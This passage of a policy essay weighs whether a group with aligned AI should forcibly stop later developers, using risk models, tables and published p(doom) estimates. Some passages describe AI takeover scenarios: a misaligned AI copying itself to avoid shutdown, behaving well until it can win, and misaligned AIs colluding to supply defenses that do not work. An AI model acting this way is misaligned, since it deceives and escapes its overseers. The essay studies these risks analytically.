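Soares accepts that a small group may have to act but denies that it should decide what comes afterwards. In 2022 he wrote that healthy worldwide cooperation would be better but does not exist, and that committees tend to work badly. He therefore thinks that whoever is in a position to prevent an AI catastrophe should do so, then return larger questions to a process that lets people's moral views develop. He compares locking in today's values to letting the ancient Romans fix theirs forever.

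He is fairly optimistic that people able to do this would want to. He thinks anyone who solves alignment must be unusually competent and clear-headed, and that most people would prefer to leave room for moral growth if they thought about it. He also says all the serious alignment researchers he knows of are trying to avoid imposing their own views.

This optimism is the weakest part of the argument. The researchers who solve alignment may not control the AI when someone uses it. Their employer could overrule them, a government could take over the project, or a thief could copy the model. Even if they kept control, the ability to solve alignment would not guarantee restraint in using the AI.

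A group that disables every other AI project also cannot avoid some influence, because it has already decided which countries lose their industry. To hand back the choice, it must still decide whether states or individuals vote, how to count dictatorships and what majority is enough. Critics of Soares doubt that people's values would converge if everyone reflected for long enough. If values did not converge, the choice of process would affect the result.

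In an interview with Robert Wiblin, the philosopher Will MacAskill suggests a more modest goal. Instead of trying to specify the ideal future, society would aim for "viatopia", a good intermediate state from which it can steer itself towards something better. He compares this to the American Constitutional Convention, which set a process for making decisions and left room for experiment. But that process excluded most people at first, including everyone enslaved, and part of the country later fought a civil war to leave the union.

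### What would make the promise credible

A group that tries to stop other AI developers may promise to give up its power later, but it faces the commitment problem, because it cannot easily bind itself to keep that promise. Rivals who doubt the promise have a reason to attack before the group succeeds.

Time limits on power help only while other people are strong enough to enforce them. The Roman Republic appointed dictators in emergencies for at most six months, and for about three centuries they gave up the office as expected. Other officials and armies of citizens could have resisted one who refused. Sulla, who had captured Rome with an army loyal to him, then held the office with no fixed limit. He resigned, but Julius Caesar became dictator for life in 44 BC. A sunset clause on AI enforcement would be much more effective if several states could switch off the enforcer's data centers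 when its authority expired.

Splitting control could also help prevent abuse. Suppose any new use of the seized chips required approval from five governments, and each had a 10 percent chance of agreeing to an abuse. If they decided independently, all five would agree only once in 100,000 times. Their decisions would probably not be independent, because they might share an interest in staying in charge, and whoever operated the AI could use it to persuade or deceive them. Any one government could also block a good use of the chips.

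The enforcer could publish its rules and accept inspectors before it acted, so that others could see what power it was giving up. This is hard to combine with a surprise attack, which depends on secrecy, but fits a negotiated agreement much better. Even under an agreement, the order of steps matters, as it did for the Baruch Plan, because whoever gives up power first has to trust the other side to follow.

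An enforcer's promise would be most convincing if the enforcer gave up the means of breaking it, for example by dismantling the reserve of chips. But then it could not stop the next developer. The promise can become fully credible only when the danger has passed, perhaps because people have found reliable defenses or learned to build safe AI. Until then, other people have to rely on the enforcer's restraint or keep enough power to resist it, and that much power might also be enough to build a dangerous AI.

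### Lasting tyranny and extinction

Most people would rather live under a dictator than die, and many lives under dictatorships are worth living. Unlike extinction, dictatorship also leaves hope of recovery. Stalin's successors released many of his prisoners after he died in 1953, and foreign armies destroyed the Nazi regime.

AI might remove many of the usual ways a tyranny ends. A regime that governed the whole world would have no foreign enemies to defeat it. If AI did the work of soldiers and police, no human forces would be left to change sides. AI could also keep enforcing a ruler's instructions after the ruler died. People who value humanity mainly for what it might still become may therefore count permanent tyranny as nearly as great a loss as extinction. Bostrom's definition of an existential catastrophe covers both extinction and the permanent ruin of humanity's potential.

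Others think some tyrannies would be worse than extinction. A regime that inflicted extreme suffering on billions of people for centuries would be an example, particularly for someone who thinks preventing suffering matters more than creating happiness. The disagreement is partly about values and partly about how cruel and permanent a tyranny would be.

The table shows how much this matters if extinction has a value of 0, a good future has a value of 100, and an attempt to stop later developers lowers the chance of extinction by five percentage points. Each percentage point of added tyranny risk lowers the chance of a good future by one point.

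| View of the tyranny | Value | Most added tyranny risk worth accepting |
|---|---|---|
| Unfree, but most people live well | 80 | 25 points |
| Harsh, with ordinary life continuing | 50 | 10 points |
| As bad as extinction | 0 | 5 points |
| Lasting and extreme suffering | −100 | 2.5 points |

People who agree on every probability can still differ by a factor of ten on how much risk of tyranny to accept. Letting later developers proceed also risks tyranny, because one of them could use an obedient AI to set one up.

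## How much danger remains if nobody is stopped

Whether stopping later developers is worth risking war or tyranny depends on how dangerous they would be if nobody stopped them. That danger depends on how likely they are to lose control of a powerful AI or misuse it, and on how well everyone else could contain the damage.

### How the risk adds up

If ten later developers each have an independent 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is about 40 percent. If all ten succeed or fail together, the chance stays at 5 percent.

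Real developers fall in between, because they share methods but apply them separately. Suppose they all copy one safety method that has a 90 percent chance of being sound. Each developer has a 1 percent chance of making a catastrophic mistake with it if it is sound, and a 41 percent chance of catastrophe if it is flawed. The risk from a single developer is 5 percent, as before, but the risk from ten is about 19 percent.

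| Later developers | Independent failures | One shared method, probably sound | All succeed or fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 14% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 19% | 5% |
| 20 | 64% | 26% | 5% |

If developers' failures are independent, the first group's success in building a safe AI is no evidence about anyone else. If the others use the same method, that success raises the chance that the method is sound from 90 to 94 percent and lowers the risk posed by ten later developers from 19 to 15 percent. The evidence is weaker if a misaligned AI could behave well until it had a chance of winning.

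AI developers share many methods and staff, but that doesn't guarantee equally safe models even inside one company, as GPT-6.1 Astra showed. Safety methods also don't stop a developer who wants to attack people. The risk of accidents at the big companies is therefore probably closest to the middle column, while the risk of deliberate misuse is closer to the independent case and grows with each new owner.

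The number of developers matters most when the risk from each is moderate. If each had a 95 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, as Yudkowsky might expect, the first two or three would almost certainly cause one. If each had a 0.1 percent chance, the total risk from ten independent developers would be only about 1 percent.

### Why defenders might lose

Some AI researchers, such as Yann LeCun, expect good AIs to stop bad ones. Byrnes (2022), in *What's the problem & Why work on it now?*, doubts this for two reasons. If nobody has solved alignment, there may be no good AIs, though this does not apply if the first group has built one. An out-of-control AI could also do things a good one would not, such as stealing, lying, and causing wars, pandemics and blackouts, and it would not have to coordinate people with different beliefs and goals before acting.

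Byrnes, who works on AI safety, thinks such an AI would not need exotic weapons. He thinks a clever, charismatic person may already be able to cause several deadly pandemics at once or trick a nuclear warning system into starting a war. An AI could also copy itself to avoid being shut down, and use military drones against survivors. People might not all unite against it. Byrnes points out that Stalin gained total control of Russia even though he would have lost a fight against all other Russians combined.

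Byrnes accepts that an AI that relied on people for electricity and chips would be unlikely to kill them by accident, because doing so would destroy it. He expects this dependence to last years, not decades, and thinks an AI might make its power irreversible in the meantime. The dependence would not restrain a human attacker who wanted mass death. In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, Herd finds Byrnes's scenario of early, all-out attacks less likely than his own, because he expects the first AGIs to follow orders.

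Defenders also have to obey the law. Barten and Martin (2025), in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, examine whether AIs that reliably follow their operators' intentions could stop a hostile AI capable of taking over the world. What they could do would depend on who operated them:

- A private security company could protect its clients' systems but might have little legal power beyond them.
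- Police could act only after someone broke the law, and only within their own country.
- An army could act abroad, but the other country might treat this as war.
- An intelligence service could act in secret, with the same danger if anyone found out.
- An AI that ran a government could do whatever the constitution allowed, but the public might not accept it.

An attacker's AI could break into servers, empty bank accounts and hire people with the money. Defenders would have advantages too, including public trust, staff and help from the authorities. But some owners might want their AI to take over, perhaps because they thought it would govern better than people do, and defenders could not lawfully stop such an AI until it broke a law. This is a strong argument against relying on private companies for protection, but a weaker one against relying on governments, which can change the law.

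Tyre argues in *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict* that even many good AIs would not make the world safe if some cheap or quiet weapon favored the attacker or the more intelligent side.

To explain what it means to favor the more intelligent side, he imagines two AIs commanding fleets of drones, one with an intelligence of 150 and the other with 100. If the less intelligent AI could make up the difference with a few extra drones, resources would matter more than intelligence, and the people who already hold most of the world's resources would be fairly safe. If it needed thousands more, a slightly smarter newcomer could defeat a much richer opponent. Cost matters because states can restrict expensive weapons. Nuclear weapons strongly favor the attacker, but only about nine countries have them because they require scarce uranium and are difficult to develop.

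Since attackers can look for the weakest point, defenders need to be ahead on every method of attack. If they had a 90 percent chance of being ahead on each of ten independent methods, they would have only a 35 percent chance of being ahead on all ten. Each new generation of AI could also invent new methods, perhaps within months.

A reader of Tyre's essay objected that Russia could choose how to attack Ukraine and still failed to conquer it. Tyre adds that German submarines severely damaged Allied shipping in the First World War, but success at sea would not by itself have won the war. He is unsure what to conclude, but replies in part that aggressors usually want to take things, not destroy everything, and that Russia could have destroyed Ukraine with nuclear weapons.

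Barten and Martin make a similar claim, which they call the "single domain theorem". If an attacker can win in one field, and winning there is enough to take over the world, defenses in every other field are useless. This is true almost by definition, so the argument depends on whether winning in any one field is enough for a takeover. Releasing a deadly virus, for example, would not by itself give anyone control of a government. But an attacker who only wanted to kill people would not need control, so one undefended field might be enough for a catastrophe.

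### Why defenders might win

The first developer starts with more resources and better AI than its followers. Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that whether this lead lasts depends on how the rate of progress changes over time. If every AI improves exponentially at the same rate, the ratio of the leader's abilities to a follower's stays the same. If progress is faster than exponential, the ratio grows. Suppose an AI's abilities double after 12 months, then after another 6, then 3, then 1.5, and a follower is always 6 months behind. The leader is 1.4 times as capable as the follower after 12 months, twice as capable after 18, and almost 5 times as capable after 22.5.

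A growing lead helps defenders if the leader is careful and willing to protect others, but it also brings the leader closer to a decisive advantage, with the dangers of unchecked power.

*The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) gives a more general reason for optimism. The name comes from game theory. In games like tic-tac-toe, where an extra move never hurts, the second player cannot have a guaranteed winning strategy, because the first player could copy it.

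Christiano applies this idea to a world where a misaligned AI controls 1 percent of resources and people control 99 percent. Jessica Taylor, another AI researcher, had argued that the people could form 99 groups, each as effective at gaining influence as the AI. By symmetry, each group should end up with as much influence as the AI, so people should keep 99 percent of all influence. The argument works only if people can copy whatever the AI does to gain influence. If the misaligned AI makes money by trading, for example, an aligned AI can trade in the same way and give the profits to people.

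Christiano does not think the assumption is exactly true, but he considers it close enough to act on. He lists eleven ways it could fail, of which failure to align AI is the most important. Several others would matter even if the first group had succeeded:

- **People are fragile.** An AI that doesn't need living things can threaten people with a plague, and they can't threaten it in the same way.
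- **A minority can make threats that a majority cannot copy.** Someone with 1 percent of the world's resources might threaten to destroy everything unless they get half.
- **People also care about the present.** If they spent a tenth of their resources on long-term influence and the AI spent everything, the AI would end up with about 9 percent of the influence instead of 1.

Wei Dai, a commenter on the essay, argued that an AI that defers to its user will also respect the user's mistakes, which a misaligned competitor can exploit.

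The argument is therefore most reassuring about a contest to earn money, build things and attract supporters, and much less so about an opponent willing to destroy what everyone else wants to keep. Christiano adds that in practice a majority can stop a harmful minority instead of copying it. That is a reason for most people and governments to act together against a dangerous developer, but not for one company to act alone.

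AI owners could also deter one another. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that states coexist more easily when defense is easier than attack and when they can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. Telling them apart is hard with AI, because the same model can find a software flaw for someone who wants to fix it or exploit it. Deterrence also works only on someone who can be found and has something to lose. Governments and large companies usually fit that description, but an escaped AI with hidden copies may not, and neither would a small group willing to die. As powerful AI becomes cheaper, more of its owners may be hard to deter.

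### Defensive acceleration

According to an abstract of Buterin's interview with Wiblin and Harris (2024), *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration and how to regulate AI*, he rejects slowing or pausing AI and prefers to speed up technologies that protect people, which he calls *defensive acceleration*. These include large-scale physical protection, such as better fortifications and the Starlink satellite network; biological protection, such as better ways to make vaccines; stronger computer security; and tools that help people recognize false information.

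*My response to AI 2027* (Buterin, 2025) answers a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives by 2027 and leads to either utopia or human extinction by 2030. Buterin prefers defenses that protect potential targets ("armor the sheep") to defenses that stop every attacker ("hunt down all the wolves"). He thinks universal surveillance is unworkable in a world without a dominant power, and that a powerful AI could take over a centralized defense system and use it to attack.

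Even if the enforcers were honest, a global enforcement network that could shut down any data center would be an obvious target for a hostile AI. Thousands of separately owned air filters and well-protected computers would be much less useful to it.

A commenter in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, doubted that people would build such defenses in time. They pointed out that even after COVID-19, governments did not end risky virus experiments, let alone invest heavily in defenses before the next disaster.

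Another weakness of defensive acceleration is that AIs would probably design many of the defenses. If all the best AIs were misaligned and cooperating, they could supply defenses that did not work. Buterin's plan is therefore safest when several independent developers have strong AIs and can check one another's work. Stopping all later developers would remove that check.

Buterin also argues that strong defenses in one field can make up for weak defenses in another. Cannons made castles obsolete, but it is not clear that they gave attackers the advantage in war as a whole. The argument holds when an attacker has to win in several fields to succeed, but not for a pandemic, because better computer security would not protect anyone from the virus.

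### Evidence from cyber security and biology

Nobody has measured a single offense-defense balance for AI, and *You Don't Understand the Offense-Defense Balance Pt. 1* calls it a misconception that there is one. Measuring one is hard partly because the effect of releasing a model depends on society's vulnerabilities and defenses as well as on the model's abilities, as *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains. The same release could therefore do more harm in a country that rarely updates its software.

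Barten and Martin estimate the balance separately for six fields. They call their estimates speculative, and they are judgments, not measurements.

| Field | Who has the advantage now | What might help defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | Attackers, strongly | Faster detection and locally made treatments |
| Cyber security | Attackers, moderately | Automatic repairs and software proven free of certain flaws |
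| Mass propaganda | Unclear, perhaps attackers | Tools that trace where content came from |
| Persuading individuals | Unclear | AI advisers that warn of manipulation |
| Physical attack | Depends on the situation | Better surveillance and sturdier infrastructure |
| Control of economic resources | Uncertain | Safe AIs already working in key industries |

Tests in 2025 were fairly encouraging for cyber defense. In August, the US defense research agency DARPA finished a contest in which seven teams' automated systems searched 54 million lines of code for planted flaws. The systems found 54 of these flaws and repaired 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that the organizers had not planted.

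BountyBench, a Stanford-led benchmark, tested AI agents on 40 known flaws in 25 real software systems. When told about the flaws, OpenAI's coding agent, using the company's o3 model, repaired 90 percent of them and exploited 47.5 percent. It found only 12.5 percent without help.

These results show that AI could help defenders fix software. But computers stay vulnerable until somebody installs the fix, as GLM 5.3's working attacks on Firefox showed. The 2025 systems are also much weaker than today's, and any improvement in finding flaws helps attackers too.

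Open-weight models trail the best models at hacking by six to seven months. If the leading companies let software makers use their best models first, the software makers would have about half a year to find and repair flaws before anyone could download an equally capable model. That is enough time to fix a browser or a cloud service, but often not hospital equipment or power stations, whose owners may replace software only once in many years.

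Biology looks worse for defenders. In April 2025, SecureBio, a nonprofit that works to prevent pandemics, and its collaborators published a test of 322 difficult questions about practical laboratory work with viruses. Expert virologists with internet access scored about 22 percent on questions in their own specialties, while OpenAI's o3 scored about 44 percent. Answering questions is much easier than making a virus, which takes equipment, materials and practical skill. But the result suggests that a lack of expert advice is no longer much of an obstacle.

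A project led by Microsoft researchers, published in *Science* in October 2025, shows how defenders can adapt. The researchers used AI tools to redesign 72 harmful proteins into more than 70,000 variants. The software that DNA suppliers use to screen orders missed many of these, but after its makers improved it, it caught about 97 percent of those most likely to work. The study was done entirely on computers, so nobody knows how many of the variants would have been harmful. An attacker could also look for a supplier that doesn't screen orders.

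Defending against a dangerous virus that is already spreading takes far longer than updating software. Scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and Britain authorized the first widely used vaccine that December. By then the virus had killed more than a million people. A lead of six or seven months over later AI developers would have been too short to get that vaccine authorized. The most useful defenses against biological threats are therefore those that people can prepare before they know which virus is coming, such as clean indoor air and stocks of good masks.

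### Lowering the risk without force

Governments and companies can lower the risk in many ways other than force, though advocates of force often compare it with doing nothing. Barten and Martin point out that a government with enough political support can already use ordinary law to block an AI project before release, and doesn't need an AI to do it. Without that support, nobody can legally stop the project, even with a powerful AI.

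The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* recommends delaying wide access to AI abilities that mainly help attackers, strengthening AI for cyber defense, reporting incidents, and protecting models from theft. A criminal group that stole a model could immediately become a later developer. *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026), also from the Federation, describes a July 2025 meeting where fifty experts discussed ways to secure model weights, the files that contain a trained model.

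Leading developers can also share their safety methods. Barten and Martin suggest using AI to help slower laboratories, academics and open-source projects adopt the best available precautions. Byrnes gives a reason to expect some to be slow to do so. People who have staked their careers on a way of building AI may not be persuaded that it is unsafe, even by a correct argument, and scientists took decades to accept evolution and plate tectonics. Laws can bind developers who remain unconvinced, but only in countries that pass and enforce them.

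Together, these measures can greatly reduce the danger even if none of them is very reliable. The example below starts with ten developers, each with an independent 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe.

| Measures taken | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|
| None | 40% |
| Seven developers adopt better methods and cut their risk to 2% | 26% |
| Defenders also contain half of all failures | 14% |
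| Regulators also stop two of the other three developers | 9% |

The right baseline for an attempt to stop later developers by force is therefore the last row, not the first. An attempt that halved the risk would remove 20 percentage points from a risk of 40 percent but less than 5 from a risk of 9 percent.

In the last row, most of the remaining risk comes from the seven developers who follow the rules. Stopping the one holdout would lower the total only from 9 to 7 percent. But if that holdout were reckless enough to have a 50 percent chance of causing a catastrophe with nobody trying to contain it, the total would be 30 percent, and stopping it would lower the total to 7 percent.

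## A worked comparison of the two dangers

A simple model can show how high the residual risk must be before a forceful attempt to stop later developers makes the world safer. It is only an illustration, because nobody has measured the quantities in it.

### The model

As before, *r* is the residual risk and *h* is the chance that the attempt itself causes a catastrophe. Let *f* be the chance that the attempt fails to stop the others. A successful attempt removes the residual risk, while a failed one multiplies it by 1.25 because rivals hide their work and move faster after an attack.

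The average risk left from later developers is then 1.25*fr*. The world avoids catastrophe only if neither the attempt nor any later developer causes one, so the total risk is 1 − (1 − *h*)(1 − 1.25*fr*).

Suppose *h* is 20 percent, *f* is 40 percent and *r* is 40 percent. Failure would raise the residual risk to 50 percent, so the average residual risk is 0.4 × 0.5, or 20 percent. The chance of escaping both dangers is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 percent. Acting therefore carries a total risk of 36 percent, slightly less than the 40 percent from not acting. If *r* is 10 percent, acting raises the total risk to 24 percent. The two choices are equally risky when *r* is one third.

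The table gives this break-even point for other values. Acting makes the world safer only if the residual risk is higher than the figure shown.

| Chance that the attempt causes a catastrophe (*h*) | Attempt fails 20% of the time | 40% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7% | 10% | 17% |
| 10% | 13% | 18% | 31% |
| 20% | 25% | 33% | 50% |
| 40% | 47% | 57% | 73% |

If the attempt fails 80 percent of the time, the harm from failure cancels the benefit from success, and acting only adds its own danger. (This holds for a residual risk of up to 80 percent. Above that, the multiplier would push the risk past certainty, so I cap it at 100 percent.)

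### Published estimates

Many people have published a "p(doom)", their probability that AI ends in catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists several. The last two columns show the model's results for these estimates, with *f* at 40 percent.

| Who | Estimate | Total risk if somebody acts, with *h* at 20% | Highest *h* at which acting still helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety scientist | 99.99% | 52% | Nearly 100% |
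| Elon Musk | About 20% | 28% | 11% |
| Dario Amodei | 10–25% | 24–30% | 5–14% |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI pioneer | 10–20% | 24–28% | 5–11% |

Yann LeCun gives no number but thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. The estimates match *r* only loosely because they cover AI in general rather than the danger left after one group has built a safe system, and because some people use "doom" to mean extinction while others include a loss of control over society.

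*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, warns that too much skepticism could be catastrophic and undue alarm could also do harm. In the model, with *h* at 20 percent, acting adds 14 points of danger if the true residual risk is 10 percent, while holding back forgoes a 25-point reduction if it is 75 percent.

Estimates for particular policies are more useful here. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) puts the risk of AI takeover at 7 percent with strong international cooperation and about ten years for safety work, and at 75 percent with almost no effort. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) summarizes a similar comparison that Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project made for *AI 2040*. "Takeoff" here means the time between an AI that automates programming and one able to take over the world.

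| Policy, attempted from early 2029 | Takeoff | Risk of takeover by a misaligned AI | Chance of a great future | Authors' odds that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified international slowdown | 6 years | 28% | 42% | 3–15% |
| Sabotage of China's program | 2–3 years | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| Domestic regulation | 1.5 years | 55% | 25% | 8–25% |
| Leading company spends some of its lead on safety | 1.1 years | 60% | 20% | 10–20% |
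| Race | 1 year | 75% | 10% | 25–50% |

Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in the exact figures but is confident that the verified slowdown is substantially better than sabotage or a race. His figures are for a world still approaching its first superintelligence, so 75 percent is not an estimate of *r* either.

Sabotage looks attractive compared with a race, but much less so compared with regulation. It lowers the risk of takeover by only five points more than regulation does, and the chance of a great future is the same. Lifland apparently expects war, concentrated power or some other harm to cancel out the gain. *AI 2040* itself warns that the risk of war is high and that a government could easily carry out the sabotage and then skip the slowdown that was supposed to justify it.

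Even people who worked on the same plan disagree about it. Greenblatt co-wrote *AI 2040*, and his earlier estimate of 7 percent for international cooperation is a quarter of Lifland's 28 percent. Daniel Kokotajlo, another co-author, puts the chance of total catastrophe under the plan at roughly 15 percent, according to Rodriguez and Cox.

### If the stop only buys time

The basic model assumes that success ends the danger permanently, but a real attempt would more likely only delay later developers.

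Lifland's figures give a rough idea of what a delay is worth. The risk of takeover falls from 75 percent with a one-year takeoff to 28 percent with a six-year one, so it halves about every three and a half years. Time alone probably doesn't explain all of that, since his slowest plan also makes AI research public. But taking the rate at face value, with the earlier values of 40 percent for *r*, 20 percent for *h* and 40 percent for *f*, the totals are:

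| How long a successful attempt delays others | Share of the residual risk that returns | Total risk if somebody acts |
|---|---|---|
| No useful time | 100% | 55% |
| 3 years | 55% | 47% |
| 8 years | 21% | 40% |
| 15 years | 5% | 37% |
| Permanently | 0% | 36% |

The attempt has to delay later developers by more than eight years to be less dangerous than doing nothing. Destroying chips once would not delay them that long. If safety research moved faster and halved the risk every year, a delay of a little over two years would be enough.

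In a comment quoted in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (thezvi, 2026), Nate Soares predicts that people working with AIs on alignment will probably settle on wrong answers, and he would prefer a full shutdown. If he is right, most of the danger returns after a short delay, and a forceful act that gains a few years is not worth taking, even for someone as worried as he is.

A delay can be too long. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), argues that the risk from AI falls during a delay while the risks that AI might have helped reduce, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, keep adding up. Agreements also tend to collapse. He cites a calculation that a country hiding 1.5 percent of its compute would need more than a decade to turn it into a decisive advantage, so a pause should have achieved its purpose by about then. He concludes that the right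 length is decades, not centuries. For example, if an agreed pause starts from a 40 percent risk that halves every three and a half years, and other dangers add half a percentage point a year, the total risk is lowest after about 14 years.

### If milder measures are available

Suppose shared safety methods, regulation and better defenses would cut the residual risk from 40 to 20 percent with little downside. Acting by force, with a total risk of 36 percent, is then clearly worse. Even if the attempt itself posed no danger (*h* = 0), the total would still be 20 percent, no better than with the milder measures. Adding force to those measures raises the total from 20 to 28 percent.

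The milder measures might not work. If they have a chance *p* of cutting the risk to 20 percent and otherwise leave it at 40 percent, the average risk is 40 − 20*p* percent, which is below 36 percent whenever *p* is above one in five.

*AI 2040* gives domestic regulation 8 to 25 percent odds and the verified slowdown 3 to 15 percent, so by its estimates one in five is not a trivial requirement. But those are odds on what the US government will choose. A group strong enough to stop every rival would have more influence over that choice than most people, and it could use its strength to bargain for an agreement.

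Much of the disagreement between Critch and Yudkowsky is about *p*. Critch does not have a low estimate of *r*, and he doesn't claim in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* that his alternative will succeed. In this example, it would only need to succeed one time in five to beat force. Yudkowsky expects anything mild to fail, which puts *p* near zero, so the right comparison is between force and doing nothing.

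### If tyranny counts for less than extinction

Suppose the 20 percent for *h* consists of 10 points of tyranny, 6 of war and 4 of disaster with the AI. If tyranny is half as bad as war or disaster, the attempt adds the equivalent of 15 points, and the break-even residual risk drops from 33 to 25 percent.

But if half of the residual risk is also tyranny, the same discount applies to both sides and the break-even point goes back to 33 percent. The discount strengthens the case for acting only when tyranny is a larger share of the danger from acting than of the danger from holding back.

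The discount is open to dispute. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* treats a very destructive war and a stable, expanding totalitarian state as possible outcomes at least as bad as extinction. If tyranny is one and a half times as bad as extinction, and the residual risk includes no tyranny, the break-even point rises to 42 percent.

Davidson (2025) argues in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, a self-described rough note, that future AI systems will probably live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person would. He concludes that a person who used AI to seize the world could plausibly be worse than an AI that seized it. Anyone who agrees should give more weight to a tyranny set up by the enforcer and less to a takeover by a later developer's AI, and both adjustments weaken the case for stopping later developers.

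### Which disagreement matters most

With *r* at 40 percent, *h* at 20 and *f* at 40, acting lowers the total risk by 4 percentage points. The next table changes one assumption at a time. A minus sign means acting raises the total risk.

| Assumption | Low value | Reduction in risk from acting | High value | Reduction in risk from acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual risk (*r*) | 10% | −14 points | 75% | 25 points |
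| Danger of the attempt (*h*) | 5% | 16 points | 40% | −12 points |
| Chance of failure (*f*) | 10% | 16 points | 70% | −8 points |
| Share of the risk that returns after a delay | 0% | 4 points | 100% | −15 points |
| Multiplier after a failed attempt | 1 | 7 points | 1.5 | 1 point |

The residual risk has the largest effect, with a swing of 39 points compared with 28 for the danger of the attempt. This ranking depends on the ranges chosen. Those for *h* and *f* are guesses, while published estimates of AI risk cover the whole range used for *r* and extend beyond it. The multiplier of 1.25 is also a guess, but it hardly affects the result.

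The journalist Timothy B. Lee, whom thezvi also quotes, is at one end of the disagreement over *r*. He doubts that superintelligence would be nearly all-powerful and finds the whole scenario implausible. If his doubts imply a residual risk of 1 percent, an attempt with a 40 percent chance of failure must have less than a 0.5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and no attack on a nuclear power could meet that standard. thezvi, who thinks superintelligence probably is coming soon, says that people who disagree should oppose any such slowdown and say so plainly.

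Yudkowsky is near the other end. If the act fails 40 percent of the time, a person who would accept a 50 percent chance (*h*) that the act itself ends in catastrophe must put the residual risk above two thirds. With a residual risk of 95 percent, which is closer to his view, acting helps as long as *h* is below 92 percent.

But his own *h* is probably either very low or very high. In *AGI Ruin* he writes that anyone who could build a powerful AI that was less than certain to kill everybody could probably get the risk below 5 percent "with only slightly more effort". He expects today's methods to produce an AI that is almost certain to kill everybody. If *h* is 95 percent, even someone who puts the residual risk at 95 percent should not act, which fits his later support for a treaty instead.

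Scher and colleagues call a halt the only acceptable way to reduce the risk of AI takeover. In the model, an agreement is attractive if consent lowers both *h* and *f*. With *h* at 5 percent and *f* at 20 percent, the agreement is worth having once the residual risk exceeds 7 percent, a level that most of the people on Axios' list already accept. If the agreement failed 60 percent of the time, the residual risk would have to exceed 17 percent.

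### What the numbers leave out

The model treats the two dangers as independent, but if alignment is hard, both are high. If alignment is equally likely to be easy, with *r* and *h* both at 5 percent, or hard, with *r* at 75 percent and *h* at 35, the averages are still 40 and 20. But the total risk of acting now is 33 percent instead of 36 because the two dangers overlap more, so this kind of correlation slightly favors acting.

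Correlated errors of judgment have the opposite effect. A laboratory that trusts its own AI and distrusts everyone else's will overestimate *r* and underestimate *h* for the same reason. If the true values are 25 and 20 percent, acting raises the total risk from 25 to 30 percent. But a laboratory that believes they are 40 and 10 percent expects acting to lower the risk from 40 to 28 percent, so it would confidently go ahead. With several such laboratories, the unilateralist's curse makes it more likely that at least one will act.

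The arithmetic also leaves out who bears the danger and whether they agreed to it. A 4-point gain might come from a war that kills people in countries that have no AI industry and had no say in the decision. Many people think causing deaths is worse than failing to prevent them, and would want a much larger gain before overriding anyone's consent. Someone who required force to at least halve the total risk would never use it with *h* at 20 percent and *f* at 40, however high the residual risk.

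The people who estimate *r* are often those who would gain power by acting on it. Musk and Amodei both run AI companies. Neither has proposed attacking rivals, and a high estimate can equally be a reason to ask for regulation of one's own company. But if a company head puts the residual risk at 25 percent, acting raises the total to 30 percent when the danger of the attempt is 20 percent, and lowers it to 21 percent when that danger is 10 percent. The choice therefore depends on how far the company can trust its own AI and its own leaders with a monopoly, which the company is poorly placed to judge impartially.
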